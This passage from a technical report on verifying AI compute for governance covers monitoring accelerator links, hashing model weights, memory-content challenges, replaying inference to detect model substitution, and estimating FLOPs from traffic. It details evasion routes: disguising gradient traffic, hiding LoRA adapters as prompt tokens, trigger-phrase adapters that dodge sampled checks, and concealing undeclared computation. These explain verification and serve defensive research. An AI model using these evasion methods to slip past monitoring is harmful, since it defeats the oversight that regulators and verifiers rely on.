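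These tests used no more than eight GPUs, and the evaders wrote their disguises in PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework, without custom kernels. Rahman and Tajdari also assumed that nobody could falsify the readings. An interposed monitor would make that assumption safer for PCIe traffic, because it measures the traffic directly. Power readings and readings from inside the GPU would still need protection. For power, however, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, obtained similar accuracy with an external current probe.

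### Checking a declared workload

The verifier's task becomes easier if the operator has to declare in advance what it will run. The verifier can then calculate what the traffic should be and check the observed traffic for differences, whereas a thief using Hermes starts with an unknown model and has to choose among all possible explanations of the traffic.

Suppose an operator declares that it is serving the 8-billion-weight model on four accelerators with tensor parallelism. The declaration implies a 16 GB weight load divided four ways and 64 exchanges in each pass through the model, each proportional in size to the number of tokens in that pass. The verifier can count those tokens independently from the token numbers on the host link. If NVLink carries an extra 16 GB every few seconds, the operator has to explain it, and the verifier doesn't need to prove that the extra traffic consists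 of gradients.

Scher and Thiergart propose a practical way to obtain the expected pattern. Inspectors get temporary access to the code while the operator runs its common, permitted workloads, and record measurements such as network activity and power draw. After that, they need only the measurements. If later measurements differ from the recorded pattern, or if the operator changes its software substantially, the inspectors look at the code again.

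This classifier has an advantage over an ordinary one because its examples come from the same machines and software that the verifier will monitor. Scher and Thiergart rate this approach as highly feasible within two years. They rate most classification without access to the code as less feasible, and they expect operators to be able to fool it. They acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they are reading is the code that is running. Giving inspectors access to the code is also a serious security risk for the operator.

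A matching pattern still leaves some room for hidden work, because the verifier has to tolerate normal variation from changes in user demand, accelerator failures and retried transfers. On a B200, NVLink can carry 0.9 TB/s in each direction, so a tolerance of 1% of that capacity allows 9 GB/s of unexplained traffic. In the ring method, each accelerator sends almost 32 GB to combine the example model's gradients, which would take about 3.6 seconds at that rate. Training software can add up the gradients from several batches before exchanging them, so the delay needn't slow the hidden training much.

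The verifier can reduce this leeway by limiting what the operator may declare. It could require fixed batch sizes, a fixed schedule of exchanges and standard kernels, and treat any extra transfer as a violation. The operator would lose some efficiency, particularly when demand is uneven. If the monitor can read the traffic, the verifier can also rerun a random sample of the declared work on trusted hardware and compare the resulting values with those in the traffic. Gradients hidden in the activations would then show up as wrong values, even if every transfer had the right size and arrived on time.

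## Checking which model weights were loaded and used

An operator's declaration normally names the model as well as the workload. The verifier can't tell an approved model from a retrained copy of the same shape by the traffic pattern, so it has to check the weights as the operator loads them.

### Hashing the load

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, usually 32 bytes long. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same one. A hash can therefore identify a set of weights without revealing them. The basic check has three steps:

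1. The evaluators hash the weights they tested, and the operator signs the hash. This commits the operator to that exact file.
2. When the operator loads the model, the monitor hashes the bytes that enter the accelerator.
3. The monitor compares the two hashes and signs a receipt with the result, the time and the accelerator's identity.

A single hash of the whole file is awkward to check in practice, because it must be computed over the bytes in order, and loading software often sends several parts of a file at once. A hash tree avoids this problem. The evaluators cut the file into chunks, hash each chunk, hash those hashes in pairs, and continue until one hash, the root, is left. The root still commits the operator to the whole file, but the monitor can check each chunk separately, given the hashes that connect it to the root. The 8-billion-weight model from the earlier examples takes up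 16 GB, or 16,000 chunks of 1 MB. Its tree has 14 levels, so checking a chunk requires 14 extra hashes, or 448 bytes. Chunks can arrive in any order, and several circuits can hash them in parallel, which helps the monitor keep up with PCIe.

Smaller chunks allow more rearrangement but need more hashes. With 4 KB pages, the chunk hashes take up 125 MB. With the 128-byte cache lines that a superchip may fetch one at a time, they take up 4 GB, a quarter of the model's size.

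Checking the weights also requires knowing which transfers contain them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) proposes getting this information from the operator. Taps on a data centre's network hash groups of packets without interpreting them. The operator supplies a manifest stating which hashes belong to which file, and trusted machines later check a sample of these claims against the stored data. The same approach would suit a monitor on an accelerator, because a device that only hashes is much easier to audit than one that has to interpret NVIDIA's commands, but the verifier would learn of a mismatch only after the model had been running for a while.

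### A correct model that fails the check

Suppose the approved file contains one small matrix, with two bytes per weight. Its first row is 0.70, −0.32, 0.11, 0.48 and its second row is −0.20, 1.40, 0.63, −0.95. The operator serves the model on two accelerators, A and B, with the left half of the matrix on A and the right half on B.

The operator also quantises the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits. Each weight becomes a whole number from −7 to 7, which fits in four bits. Each row has one scale, which multiplies its whole numbers to convert them back to weights. The scale is the row's largest weight, ignoring sign, divided by 7, which is 0.1 for the first row and 0.2 for the second.

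| Method | Accelerator A | Accelerator B |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | 0.70, −0.32, −0.20, 1.40 | 0.11, 0.48, 0.63, −0.95 |
| Quantise, then split | 7, −3, −1, 7 | 1, 5, 3, −5 |
| Split, then quantise each half | 7, −3, −1, 7 | 2, 7, 5, −7 |

The approved hash covers 16 bytes. With quantisation, A receives only six bytes, which hold four small whole numbers and two scales. The hash of these six bytes doesn't match the hash of the file or of any chunk of it, even though the operator has loaded the right model.

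Splitting alone is manageable if the chunks are small enough. With two weights per chunk, A's half is chunks 1 and 3, and B's is chunks 2 and 4. Quantisation changes every byte, so no choice of chunk size helps. The quantised values also depend on the software. In the last row of the table, B computes its own scales from its half of the matrix and gets different numbers, even though both methods are legitimate.

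The solution is to approve the converted weights as well. On trusted hardware, the evaluators run the operator's declared conversion on the approved file, split the result among the accelerators as declared, and hash each accelerator's share in the form that will cross the link. Loading software may also pad, transpose or merge matrices, so the declaration has to include those steps. The operator needs new hashes whenever it changes the layout or a software update affects the conversion.

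The parties must also agree on whether a quantised model still counts as the approved one. Quantisation rounds weights, for example from 0.48 to 0.5, and billions of such changes can affect a model's behaviour, so the evaluators should preferably test the version that customers will use.

This solution works only if the conversion happens before the weights cross the link. If a kernel quantises them on the accelerator, the original bytes cross the link and match the approved hash, but the accelerator then computes with numbers that the monitor never recorded. The verifier has to check the kernel to know how it changed the weights.

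### Other routes and encrypted loads

A drive or network card can bypass the CPU and write weights directly into HBM by DMA. On machines where the accelerator's host link is PCIe, the weights still cross that link, so a monitor there can hash them. In a large cluster, one accelerator may receive the weights and send copies to the rest over NVLink. The monitor then has to check the copies' hashes on NVLink too, or it will have no record of a load for most of the accelerators. The accelerator sending the copies could also change them first. In reinforcement learning, new weights arrive regularly, and each version needs its own approved hash.

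If traffic is encrypted with a new key each session, the same weights look different every time they cross the link, so they can't be compared directly. A monitor with the key can decrypt the weights before hashing them. A monitor without it can hash the encrypted bytes. The operator later gives the key to trusted chips, which encrypt the approved weights in the same way and check that the result has the recorded hash. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* mentions giving the keys to a third party as one way to adapt hashing taps to encrypted traffic, but doesn't develop the idea.

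### What a match leaves open

A match with the approved weights proves that those bytes entered a particular accelerator at a particular time. But the operator could load them and never use them. A kernel could change them after they arrive, as every training step does. HBM could also already contain other weights, from an earlier load that the monitor missed or from training on the accelerator itself.

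The change can also be very small. Developers often customise a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the output of the original ones. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 has two matrices of 4,096 by 16, or 131,072 numbers in total. Adapting four such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers takes 34 MB, about 0.2% of the model's size.

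An adapter of that size crosses PCIe in about half a millisecond, and an operator could disguise it as 8.4 million prompt tokens. The hash of the main weights would still match, so to catch the adapter at the link, the monitor would have to account for every byte that entered the accelerator, not just the large transfers.

### Cutting the power before a load

HBM loses its contents shortly after losing power, though more slowly when cold. If the verifier cuts the power for a few minutes before a load, no weights from earlier work remain in HBM, and any that appear later must have crossed a link or come from a computation after the restart. The power switch should be inside the secure enclosure, under the monitor's control.

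Other devices can keep a copy of the old weights, so the verifier has to cut power to the whole scale-up domain at once, including the CPUs. Otherwise, an accelerator that stayed on could send the old weights back over NVLink. Drives keep their data without power, but they can be disconnected or overwritten with random data, which Cankaya expects to take hours.

Power-cycling an accelerator clears what was in its memory but doesn't protect the weights loaded afterward. An operator can modify those weights as soon as the accelerator resumes work, or send in an adapter disguised as prompts.

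### Asking for the memory's contents

Baker and colleagues suggest that a monitor able to send data as well as record it could test what a cluster's memory contains. The monitor would upload enough data to fill the memory and then request the data back. An operator who kept anything else in memory would have to discard part of the upload.

On a B200 serving the 16 GB model, the monitor would pause the work, leave the weights in place, and fill the remaining 176 GB with random numbers. The fill takes just under three seconds over PCIe. The monitor then requests small blocks at random addresses, either from a program on the accelerator or by DMA. If a fraction p of the expected data is missing, the chance that at least one of n queries hits missing data is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1% missing, which is 1.9 GB on a B200, 300 queries detect it about 95% of the time.

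How well this catches an adapter depends on whether the operator has merged it into the main weights. A merged adapter takes up no extra space, but it changes matrices that make up about 27% of the model. Ten queries about the weights would reveal the change about 96% of the time, unless the operator had kept a copy of the 4.3 GB of original matrices. A separate adapter leaves the main weights intact and displaces only 34 MB of the random filler. Finding that gap with 95% probability takes about 17,000 queries, which is still practical. However, the driver and the program answering the queries also need memory. If the verifier allows 1 GB for them, nearly 30 such adapters would fit in that space.

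The test also assumes that the accelerator can't get a missing block from somewhere else in time to answer. Cankaya compares the response times for a server's memory:

| Location of the block | Approximate response time |
|---|---|
| Memory in the same server | 0.07–0.2 microseconds |
| Memory in another server, through the network cards | 1–2 microseconds |
| One of the fastest solid-state drives | 3 microseconds |

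The network card's timing varies by tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds when the software bypasses the operating system, so the extra delay of reaching another server's memory should be about ten times that variation. The verifier must own the clock, and the operator must not be able to predict the queries. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's. Memories within a scale-up domain are closer together, and where their response times can't be told apart, the verifier has to fill them all at once.

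A simpler option for an interposed monitor is to block traffic. If the monitor blocks all NVLink traffic and allows only queries and answers on the host link, the accelerator can't fetch anything from outside the package. This wouldn't work on a superchip unless the monitor also controlled the coherent link to the CPU.

The accelerator could still recreate missing data instead of storing it, so the random numbers should come from the verifier rather than from a formula the accelerator can rerun. Trained weights can often be compressed slightly without loss, so an operator could also free some space by storing them compressed and unpacking each block on request. A strict time limit on responses helps prevent this. Cankaya cites an earlier system, SAGE, in which a protected program on the CPU times a checksum running on the GPU across a PCIe connection. The checksum occupies all the GPU's multiprocessors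 and registers, leaving no room to hide data there.

Even a perfect answer, like any snapshot of memory, doesn't show that the accelerator used the weights. The verifier has to look at the model's output for evidence of use.

### Why the same model gives different answers

Some commercial services already appear to substitute models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues, who tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models using only the services' answers, and found that 11 gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. A verifier with the approved weights and a log of requests can rerun the requests on trusted hardware and compare the results directly. The monitor can support this by hashing the tokens as they pass over the host link, so that the operator can't rewrite the log later.

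An honest operator and the verifier may get different results from the same model. Some of this variation is deliberate, because models usually choose each token at random, weighted by probability. Recording the random number generator's seed lets the verifier reproduce those choices. Most of the remaining variation comes from rounding.

Because computers round numbers, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Accelerators divide long sums among many parallel units, and the order of addition depends on the GPU, the software and the number of requests processed together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly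 equal scores. All the text after that point may then differ. *Seal, Then Sample*, a 2026 paper on cryptographic proofs, reports that 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs matched token for token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a more extreme example, in which 1,000 runs of one large model on the same prompt gave 80 different answers without deliberate randomness.

### Reproducing every bit

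In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results when the GPU model, software versions, number format, division among accelerators and batch size were all the same. Two physical GPUs of the same model also gave the same results. The number of other requests in a batch could affect the result, but their contents never did. The only true randomness came from some kernels for integer-quantised models, in which parallel units add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

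Most of these conditions stay fixed while a service is running. The operator only has to record one number for each pass through the model, the batch size. The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary CPUs that reproduced the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs, including during a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. The program is slow, but the verifier only needs to check a sample.

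Other designs change how the operator runs the model. Custom kernels can make results independent of batch size. One published set reduced throughput by about 20%, though DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own kernels. Baker and colleagues suggest integer arithmetic, because the order of addition doesn't affect the result if overflows are handled consistently. They also note that some mixture-of-experts models send a token to a different expert when the preferred one is busy with other requests. For those models, the verifier has to repeat the whole batch.

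Exact replay gives the verifier a pass-or-fail result. A verifier that compares only tokens would miss any change that never altered a token, but such a change would normally cause a failure if the operator also commits to hashes of the activations.

### Testing despite the noise

Karvonen and colleagues accept some noise and measure whether there is too much of it. Their method, Token-DiFR, relies on a common way of running the lottery. The software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier can generate the same random numbers. It feeds the prompt and the operator's answer through the approved model in a single pass, which is several times faster than generating the answer again. For each position, it calculates

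δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c])

where c is the token the operator claims, v is the verifier's choice, ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number and T is the temperature, which sets the strength of the randomness. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. If rounding has swapped two nearly tied tokens, δ is small. A token that the approved model would hardly ever have chosen gives a large value. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

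Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, changing one setting at a time. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. They scored detection by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and considered only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms.

| Change by the operator | Output tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
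| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | About 300 (AUC above 0.999) |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 |
| 8-bit attention cache instead of 16-bit | 1,000–5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand, but missed in one setting |

The basic score missed the change in temperature for the 30-billion-weight model when the honest runs came from a mixture of A100 and H200 GPUs, because the normal differences among those runs hid it. It also missed a simulated fault in which the software chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Using the same hardware as the operator solved both problems, as did counting rare, large differences more heavily.

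The shared seed makes the test much harder to fool. A simpler method checks whether the answer is likely, on average, under the approved model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that method by adjusting the temperature of a quantised model until the averages matched, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantisation. The operator must commit to the seed before generating the answer, because otherwise it could search for a seed that would let a short answer from another model pass. The tests didn't cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

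Karvonen and colleagues also tried comparing activations, which the operator compresses into a short fingerprint for each token. This method detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens. But the fingerprint shows only that the approved model could have processed the text, not that the approved model wrote it. An operator could generate text with a forbidden model, run it through the approved one, and submit the resulting fingerprints. A company that substitutes models to save money would gain nothing from this, since it would still have to run the expensive model, but a state hiding a forbidden model might willingly accept the extra expense.

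### How much freedom the noise leaves

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to a thief who controls a server and hides stolen weights in a model's answers. It examines how much information the thief can hide using only tokens the verifier would accept. For about 2% of tokens, rounding could change the choice even with a fixed seed. For a model with 30 billion weights, the test limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. Stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The abstract gives the false-positive rate as below 10⁻², but the main text gives 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower.

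The result also matters for model substitution, because a forbidden model's output could differ from the approved model's only at the few undetermined tokens. If nearly every token must match, the forbidden model can't write a different essay. But Rinberg and colleagues assume that the log is complete and trustworthy, that the operator can't predict which requests the verifier will check, and that the server has no other way to send data out. They also warn that an attacker might find prompts with many more undetermined tokens.

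The verifier should inspect the operator's code as well as the answers it produces. Baker and colleagues point out that the declared program could itself swap in a safer model for safety-related questions. If the verifier reruns that program without examining it, the rerun will make the same swap and its answers will match the operator's.

### Proving or recomputing only part of the work

A verifier can check parts of a request instead of repeating all of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the operator records and hashes the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The customer then picks a block, loads it into a protected area of a processor, and recomputes it. With pipeline parallelism, some of these activations already cross NVLink, so a monitor could hash them as they passed and prevent the operator from inventing them afterwards.

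The timing of such commitments matters. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) notes that if the verifier requests evidence only after an answer, the operator can serve customers with one model and answer the verifier with another. In its method, the operator commits to a record of the model's internal features, extracted by a sparse autoencoder. The paper also provides rare evidence about adapters, because attackers used LoRA adapters of up to rank 128 to make a substitute model imitate the approved one's features. The test still detected the substitutes, with scores at least 2.78 times the threshold on a small model and 40 to 260 times on a larger one. Detecting a small adapter on the approved model is a different problem, because most of the features would already match.

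Zero-knowledge proofs are the most direct way to connect the approved hash to the output. They let an operator prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. In *NanoZK* (2026), the proof for each layer depends on a commitment to the weights, so an operator who runs different weights can't produce a valid proof. Producing proofs is still very slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports 5.4 hours to prepare a 70-billion-weight model and 13.9 hours for a single inference, even though the operator proved only five of the 163 pieces of the calculation. Checking the proof took 46 seconds. If the verifier picks the five pieces at random, tampering with a single piece goes undetected about 97% of the time.

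### What re-running would miss

Karvonen and colleagues' tests of number formats, seeds, temperature and sampling faults give only a rough idea of how well the method would detect an adapter. An adapter that changed the model's scores as much as 4-bit rounding does would probably be detected within a few hundred tokens. One with a smaller effect than the temperature change they tested could be indistinguishable from noise on mixed hardware. An adapter's size is a poor predictor of whether it would be detected, because a 34 MB adapter can change a model's behaviour completely or hardly at all.

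An operator could also train the adapter to change the model's answers only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Answers to all other requests would be almost the same as the approved model's, so a random sample would probably miss the change. By Cankaya's calculation, 3,000 clean checks give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the answers are false, however many there are in total. But if one request in a million contains the phrase, 3,000 checks have only a 0.3% chance of including one. Exact replay wouldn't help, because the verifier would still have to pick a request that contains the phrase.

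Re-running logged requests can't detect one that was never logged. An operator could use the approved model for every customer and run a second model for its own purposes on the same accelerators, as long as the second model's results left by some other route or stayed inside. The verifier would still find every logged answer correct. To detect the second model, the verifier would need to know whether the declared requests account for all the computation the accelerators performed.

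## Estimating how many operations were performed

Rules on AI development often set a limit in FLOPs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls such a limit a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer can face extra obligations for a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs to train. A monitor on the links can't count operations directly, because they happen inside the package and most of their results stay there. The verifier has to estimate the count from the monitor's clock, its record of the traffic and whatever the operator declares.

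### Peak rate multiplied by time

The simplest upper limit on the number of operations is the accelerator's peak rate multiplied by the time it had power, which can be calculated without observing any traffic. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives the H100's peak as about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second with 8-bit numbers. At that rate, a thousand H100s need at least 58 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOPs, whatever software they run. If the monitor controls the power switch and has its own clock, the verifier only has to trust the manufacturer's figure for the peak rate, with some allowance for overclocking.

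This bound must assume the fastest number format the chip supports. The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOPs per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, so an operator can reach a limit twice as fast by switching from 16 bits to 8.

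Developers estimate their own computation by adding one more factor. The guidelines give the formula as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of accelerators, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate and U the utilisation, the average share of the peak that the accelerators achieved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers apply the same formula to each customer, using their allocation logs, billing records and usage figures, and report the results twice a year.

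The guidelines use the example of a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. With the 16-bit peak and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the formula gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. A verifier who knew only the time would have to allow for as many as 2.7 × 10²⁴, about four times as much, because the unknown utilisation and the unknown number format each add a factor of two. Utilisation of about 50% is realistic for a large run. *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (Anthony, Michalowicz et al., 2024) cites a 175-billion-weight model whose developers achieved 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs.

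The upper bound from powered time is much looser for an accelerator that generates text, because this work has low arithmetic intensity. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations an accelerator performs for each byte it moves over a particular connection. An H100 can perform about 600 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM. If it serves 32 users at once, it performs only 64 operations for each one-byte weight it reads, a multiplication and an addition per user, so it can't exceed about 11% of its peak. The bound is therefore at least nine times the number of operations it performed. Powered time gives no lower bound, because the accelerator could have been idle.

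### Operations in a declared training run

If the operator declares the size of the model and the number of training tokens, the verifier can calculate how many operations the run should have taken. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One produces the gradients for the weights, and the other produces the gradients that go back to the previous layer. They add another 4 FLOPs, so for a dense model

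C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. One of the guidelines' examples has 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs.

This formula leaves out attention, the work of comparing each token with the others in its sequence, which grows with the length of the sequence. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) includes a term for attention, which adds about 13% for the 8-billion-weight model from earlier sections, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, at a sequence length of 4,096 tokens. Attention adds much more for long documents. Cankaya estimates that it takes as many operations as the feed-forward part of a layer when the context is about three times the model's width, or roughly 12,000 tokens here. The guidelines recommend the simple formula for models with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context,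 a condition that practically every language model meets. This looks like a mistake, because attention's share of the operations depends on the model's width, not its total number of parameters.

The declared figure can also differ for legitimate reasons from the number of operations the hardware performed. Training software often discards activations during the forward pass to save memory, then recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing all of them takes another forward pass, so the hardware performs about 8 FLOPs per weight per token, of which only 6 count as work on the model. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish model FLOPs from hardware FLOPs. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ FLOPs but took 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier simply tolerates such gaps, an operator could use the undeclared operations for another substantial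 training run.

The European Commission lets developers leave recomputation, evaluations and failed experiments out of the legal total, and accepts estimates within 30%. The total does include the work of generating synthetic data that is later discarded, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the work of generating all 100. Applying these rules to a hardware count requires knowing the purpose of each computation.

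### Gradient traffic and the size of the model

In data parallelism, accelerators exchange gradients through an all-reduce, which adds up blocks of numbers from several accelerators and gives each of them the total. In the ring method, each of p accelerators sends 2(p − 1)/p times the size of the block. With 16-bit gradients, each accelerator sends 3.5 bytes per weight in a group of eight, and the amount approaches 4 bytes in large groups, which gives the 32 GB per step for the 8-billion-weight model.

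The formula works well on honest training jobs. Anthony and colleagues compared it with the traffic they logged on the Frontier supercomputer for models of up to 13 billion weights and found good agreement. If a verifier knows that a job uses ring all-reduce with 16-bit gradients, it can divide the bytes by four to find the size of the model. Other methods need a different divisor:

| Method of combining gradients | Bytes sent per weight per step | 8-billion-weight model |
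|---|---|---|
| Ring, 16-bit gradients | 4 | 32 GB |
| Ring, 32-bit gradients | 8 | 64 GB |
| ZeRO-3, which also splits the weights among accelerators, 16-bit | 6 | 48 GB |
| Switches add up 16-bit gradients on the way | 2 | 16 GB |

A burst of 48 GB could therefore come from an 8-billion-weight model using ZeRO-3 or a 12-billion-weight model using the ring method.

Knowing the model's size isn't enough to calculate the number of operations from gradient traffic, because that traffic doesn't depend on the number of tokens processed. There is one gradient per weight, however many tokens contribute to it. Suppose an accelerator training the 8-billion-weight model processes 10,000 tokens before an exchange. It performs 6 × 8 billion × 10,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and sends 32 GB. If it processes 200,000 tokens, it performs 9.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 20 times as many, and still sends 32 GB.

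Both cases are ordinary. A batch of 4 million tokens gives 10,000 tokens to each of 400 accelerators, or 200,000 to each of 20. An accelerator can process the larger share in pieces and add up the gradients before exchanging them. Avesani and colleagues give an example with a small model on eight GPUs, where each GPU processes two groups of 32,768 tokens before exchanging gradients once. Processing four groups instead would have doubled the computation without changing the amount of data exchanged.

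The time between exchanges narrows the estimate somewhat. At an H100's peak 16-bit rate, the smaller share takes at least half a second and the larger one at least 9.7 seconds, so a one-second gap rules out the larger share at that precision. But this only applies the same time bound to a single step.

A verifier might also assume that developers avoid enormous batches, because beyond the critical batch size, adding tokens hardly improves the update to the weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assume a batch of 4 million tokens. Multiplying the number of exchanges by a few million tokens gives a plausible ceiling on the tokens processed in an efficient run, but an operator who wants to hide computation can accept the waste of larger batches.

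Model size is a poor guide to total computation. Among the European Commission's examples, a model with 600 million weights took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, more than one with 3.8 billion weights, because it trained on 11 times as many tokens.

### Activation traffic and the number of tokens

Tensor parallelism is more informative because the accelerators exchange activations for every token. The shape of a standard layer determines the ratio of operations to traffic in the forward pass. The model's width, h, is the number of values that represent each token.

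1. A layer has about 12h² weights, of which 4h² are in the attention part and 8h² in the feed-forward part.
2. At 2 FLOPs per weight, the forward pass takes 24h² FLOPs per token.
3. The accelerators perform an all-reduce after each of the two parts. Each one covers h values, or 2h bytes at 16 bits, so a layer produces 4h bytes of reduced activations per token.
4. Dividing 24h² by 4h gives 6h FLOPs per byte.

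For a model with h = 8,192, that is about 49,000 FLOPs per byte.

This ratio covers the whole group of accelerators and uses the size of the blocks, not the bytes a monitor would record on one accelerator's link. In a group of eight, each accelerator performs an eighth of the operations, or 3h² per token in each layer. It sends 7h bytes in the ring method, so its monitor records one byte for every 3h/7 (about 3,500) FLOPs. A verifier who confused the two ratios would be wrong by a factor of 14.

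In training, there is also a backward pass. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) shows that the accelerators combine the output of each part of the layer in the forward pass and the gradients at each part's input in the backward pass. The backward pass therefore has as many all-reduces as the forward pass. It has twice as many operations, so the ratio for a whole training step is 9h, or about 74,000 FLOPs per byte.

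Recomputing all the activations repeats the forward pass's traffic as well as its operations. Anthony and colleagues count six all-reduces per layer in this case, two each for the forward pass, the recomputation and the backward pass. The ratio is 8h if the verifier counts every operation the hardware performed, or 6h if it leaves out the recomputed operations, as the European Commission allows.

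Changing the number format changes the traffic but not the number of operations. *Flash Communication* (2024) describes a way to compress activations before the all-reduce to speed up text generation. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the operations per byte of traffic, and going from 16 to 4 quadruples them.

Long contexts also raise the ratio. When a model generates a token, it compares that token with every earlier one in the attention cache, which takes about 4h FLOPs per layer for each earlier token, while the size of the all-reduce stays the same. With S tokens of context, the forward ratio becomes 6h + S. For the model with h = 8,192, a 49,000-token context doubles the number of operations per byte.

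In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of operations depends on the active weights, the ones the model uses for a given token. If each token goes to one expert a quarter the size of the usual feed-forward part, the forward ratio for tensor parallelism falls to 3h. If it goes to two full-sized experts, the ratio rises to 10h, but the all-reduces are the same in both cases. Gradient traffic can lead to an overestimate of the operations, because every weight has a gradient. A model with 8 billion weights, of which 1 billion are active for each token, can produce the same 32 GB of gradient traffic as the dense model while performing an eighth of the operations.

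The table gives forward-pass ratios for the three methods that send activations, assuming 16-bit numbers and h = 8,192. The byte counts are again the block sizes.

| Method | Bytes per token | FLOPs per byte | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 4h per layer | 6h | 49,000 |
| Pipeline parallelism with n layers per accelerator | 2h per boundary | 12hn | 980,000 for ten layers |
| Expert parallelism with experts of width w | 4h per expert used | About w | 2,000 for narrow experts, 33,000 for wide ones |

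In pipeline parallelism, the ratio depends on how many layers each accelerator processes between transfers. Developers can change this by interleaving, which gives each accelerator several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, this reduces idle time but makes each token cross the links more often. The expert-parallelism row assumes experts with two weight matrices and counts only the operations those experts perform. Its ratio depends on the inner width of the experts, which doesn't affect the size of any transfer.

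With a complete declaration, the verifier can use the traffic to check the number of tokens. The 8-billion-weight model produces about 1.05 MB of reduced activations per token in training without recomputation, so 34 GB corresponds to one batch of 32,768 tokens. Multiplying the 34 GB by 9h gives 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, compared with 1.6 × 10¹⁵ from the 6PD formula. The traffic estimate is about a fifth lower because the model has more weights than the 12h² rule predicts, partly in the tables that convert words to numbers and back. This difference is within the European Commission's 30% margin.

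### Traffic without a declaration

These ratios describe software that follows a known pattern and are not hardware limits. An operator who declares nothing, or declares falsely, can run software with higher or lower ratios.

The traffic gives no useful lower bound on the number of operations because an accelerator can send data without calculating anything. Its copy engine could transmit 32 GB of random numbers every ten seconds, and a monitor that assumed data parallelism would record this as a training run. Encryption makes training traffic easier to fake, since random numbers look the same as encrypted gradients.

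The record of bytes and times also gives no upper bound on the number of operations lower than the accelerator's peak rate multiplied by the elapsed time. Between two transfers, an accelerator can keep multiplying matrices that are already in its HBM. Heavy traffic doesn't show that the accelerator was too busy communicating to compute, because the copy engine can move data while the Tensor Cores work. The same record could therefore come from an accelerator that performed almost no operations or from one that performed nearly as many as it could.

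### How data movement limits large training runs

A very large training run needs a lot of communication, because splitting the work among more accelerators gives each one smaller matrices, which reduces its operations faster than its traffic. If a group of accelerators holds a square piece of a weight matrix, halving each side of the piece cuts the operations per token to a quarter but the activation traffic only to half. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that, for a server with eight H100s, pieces narrower than about 26,400 numbers leave the processors waiting for the network.

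The paper also estimates that, for a run that has to finish in three months, utilisation begins to fall significantly at about 10²⁸ FLOPs with 2024 technology. Faster links between servers can move that point to about 10³⁰ FLOPs. A run of more than about 10³¹ FLOPs isn't feasible even at low utilisation, because training steps have to happen in order.

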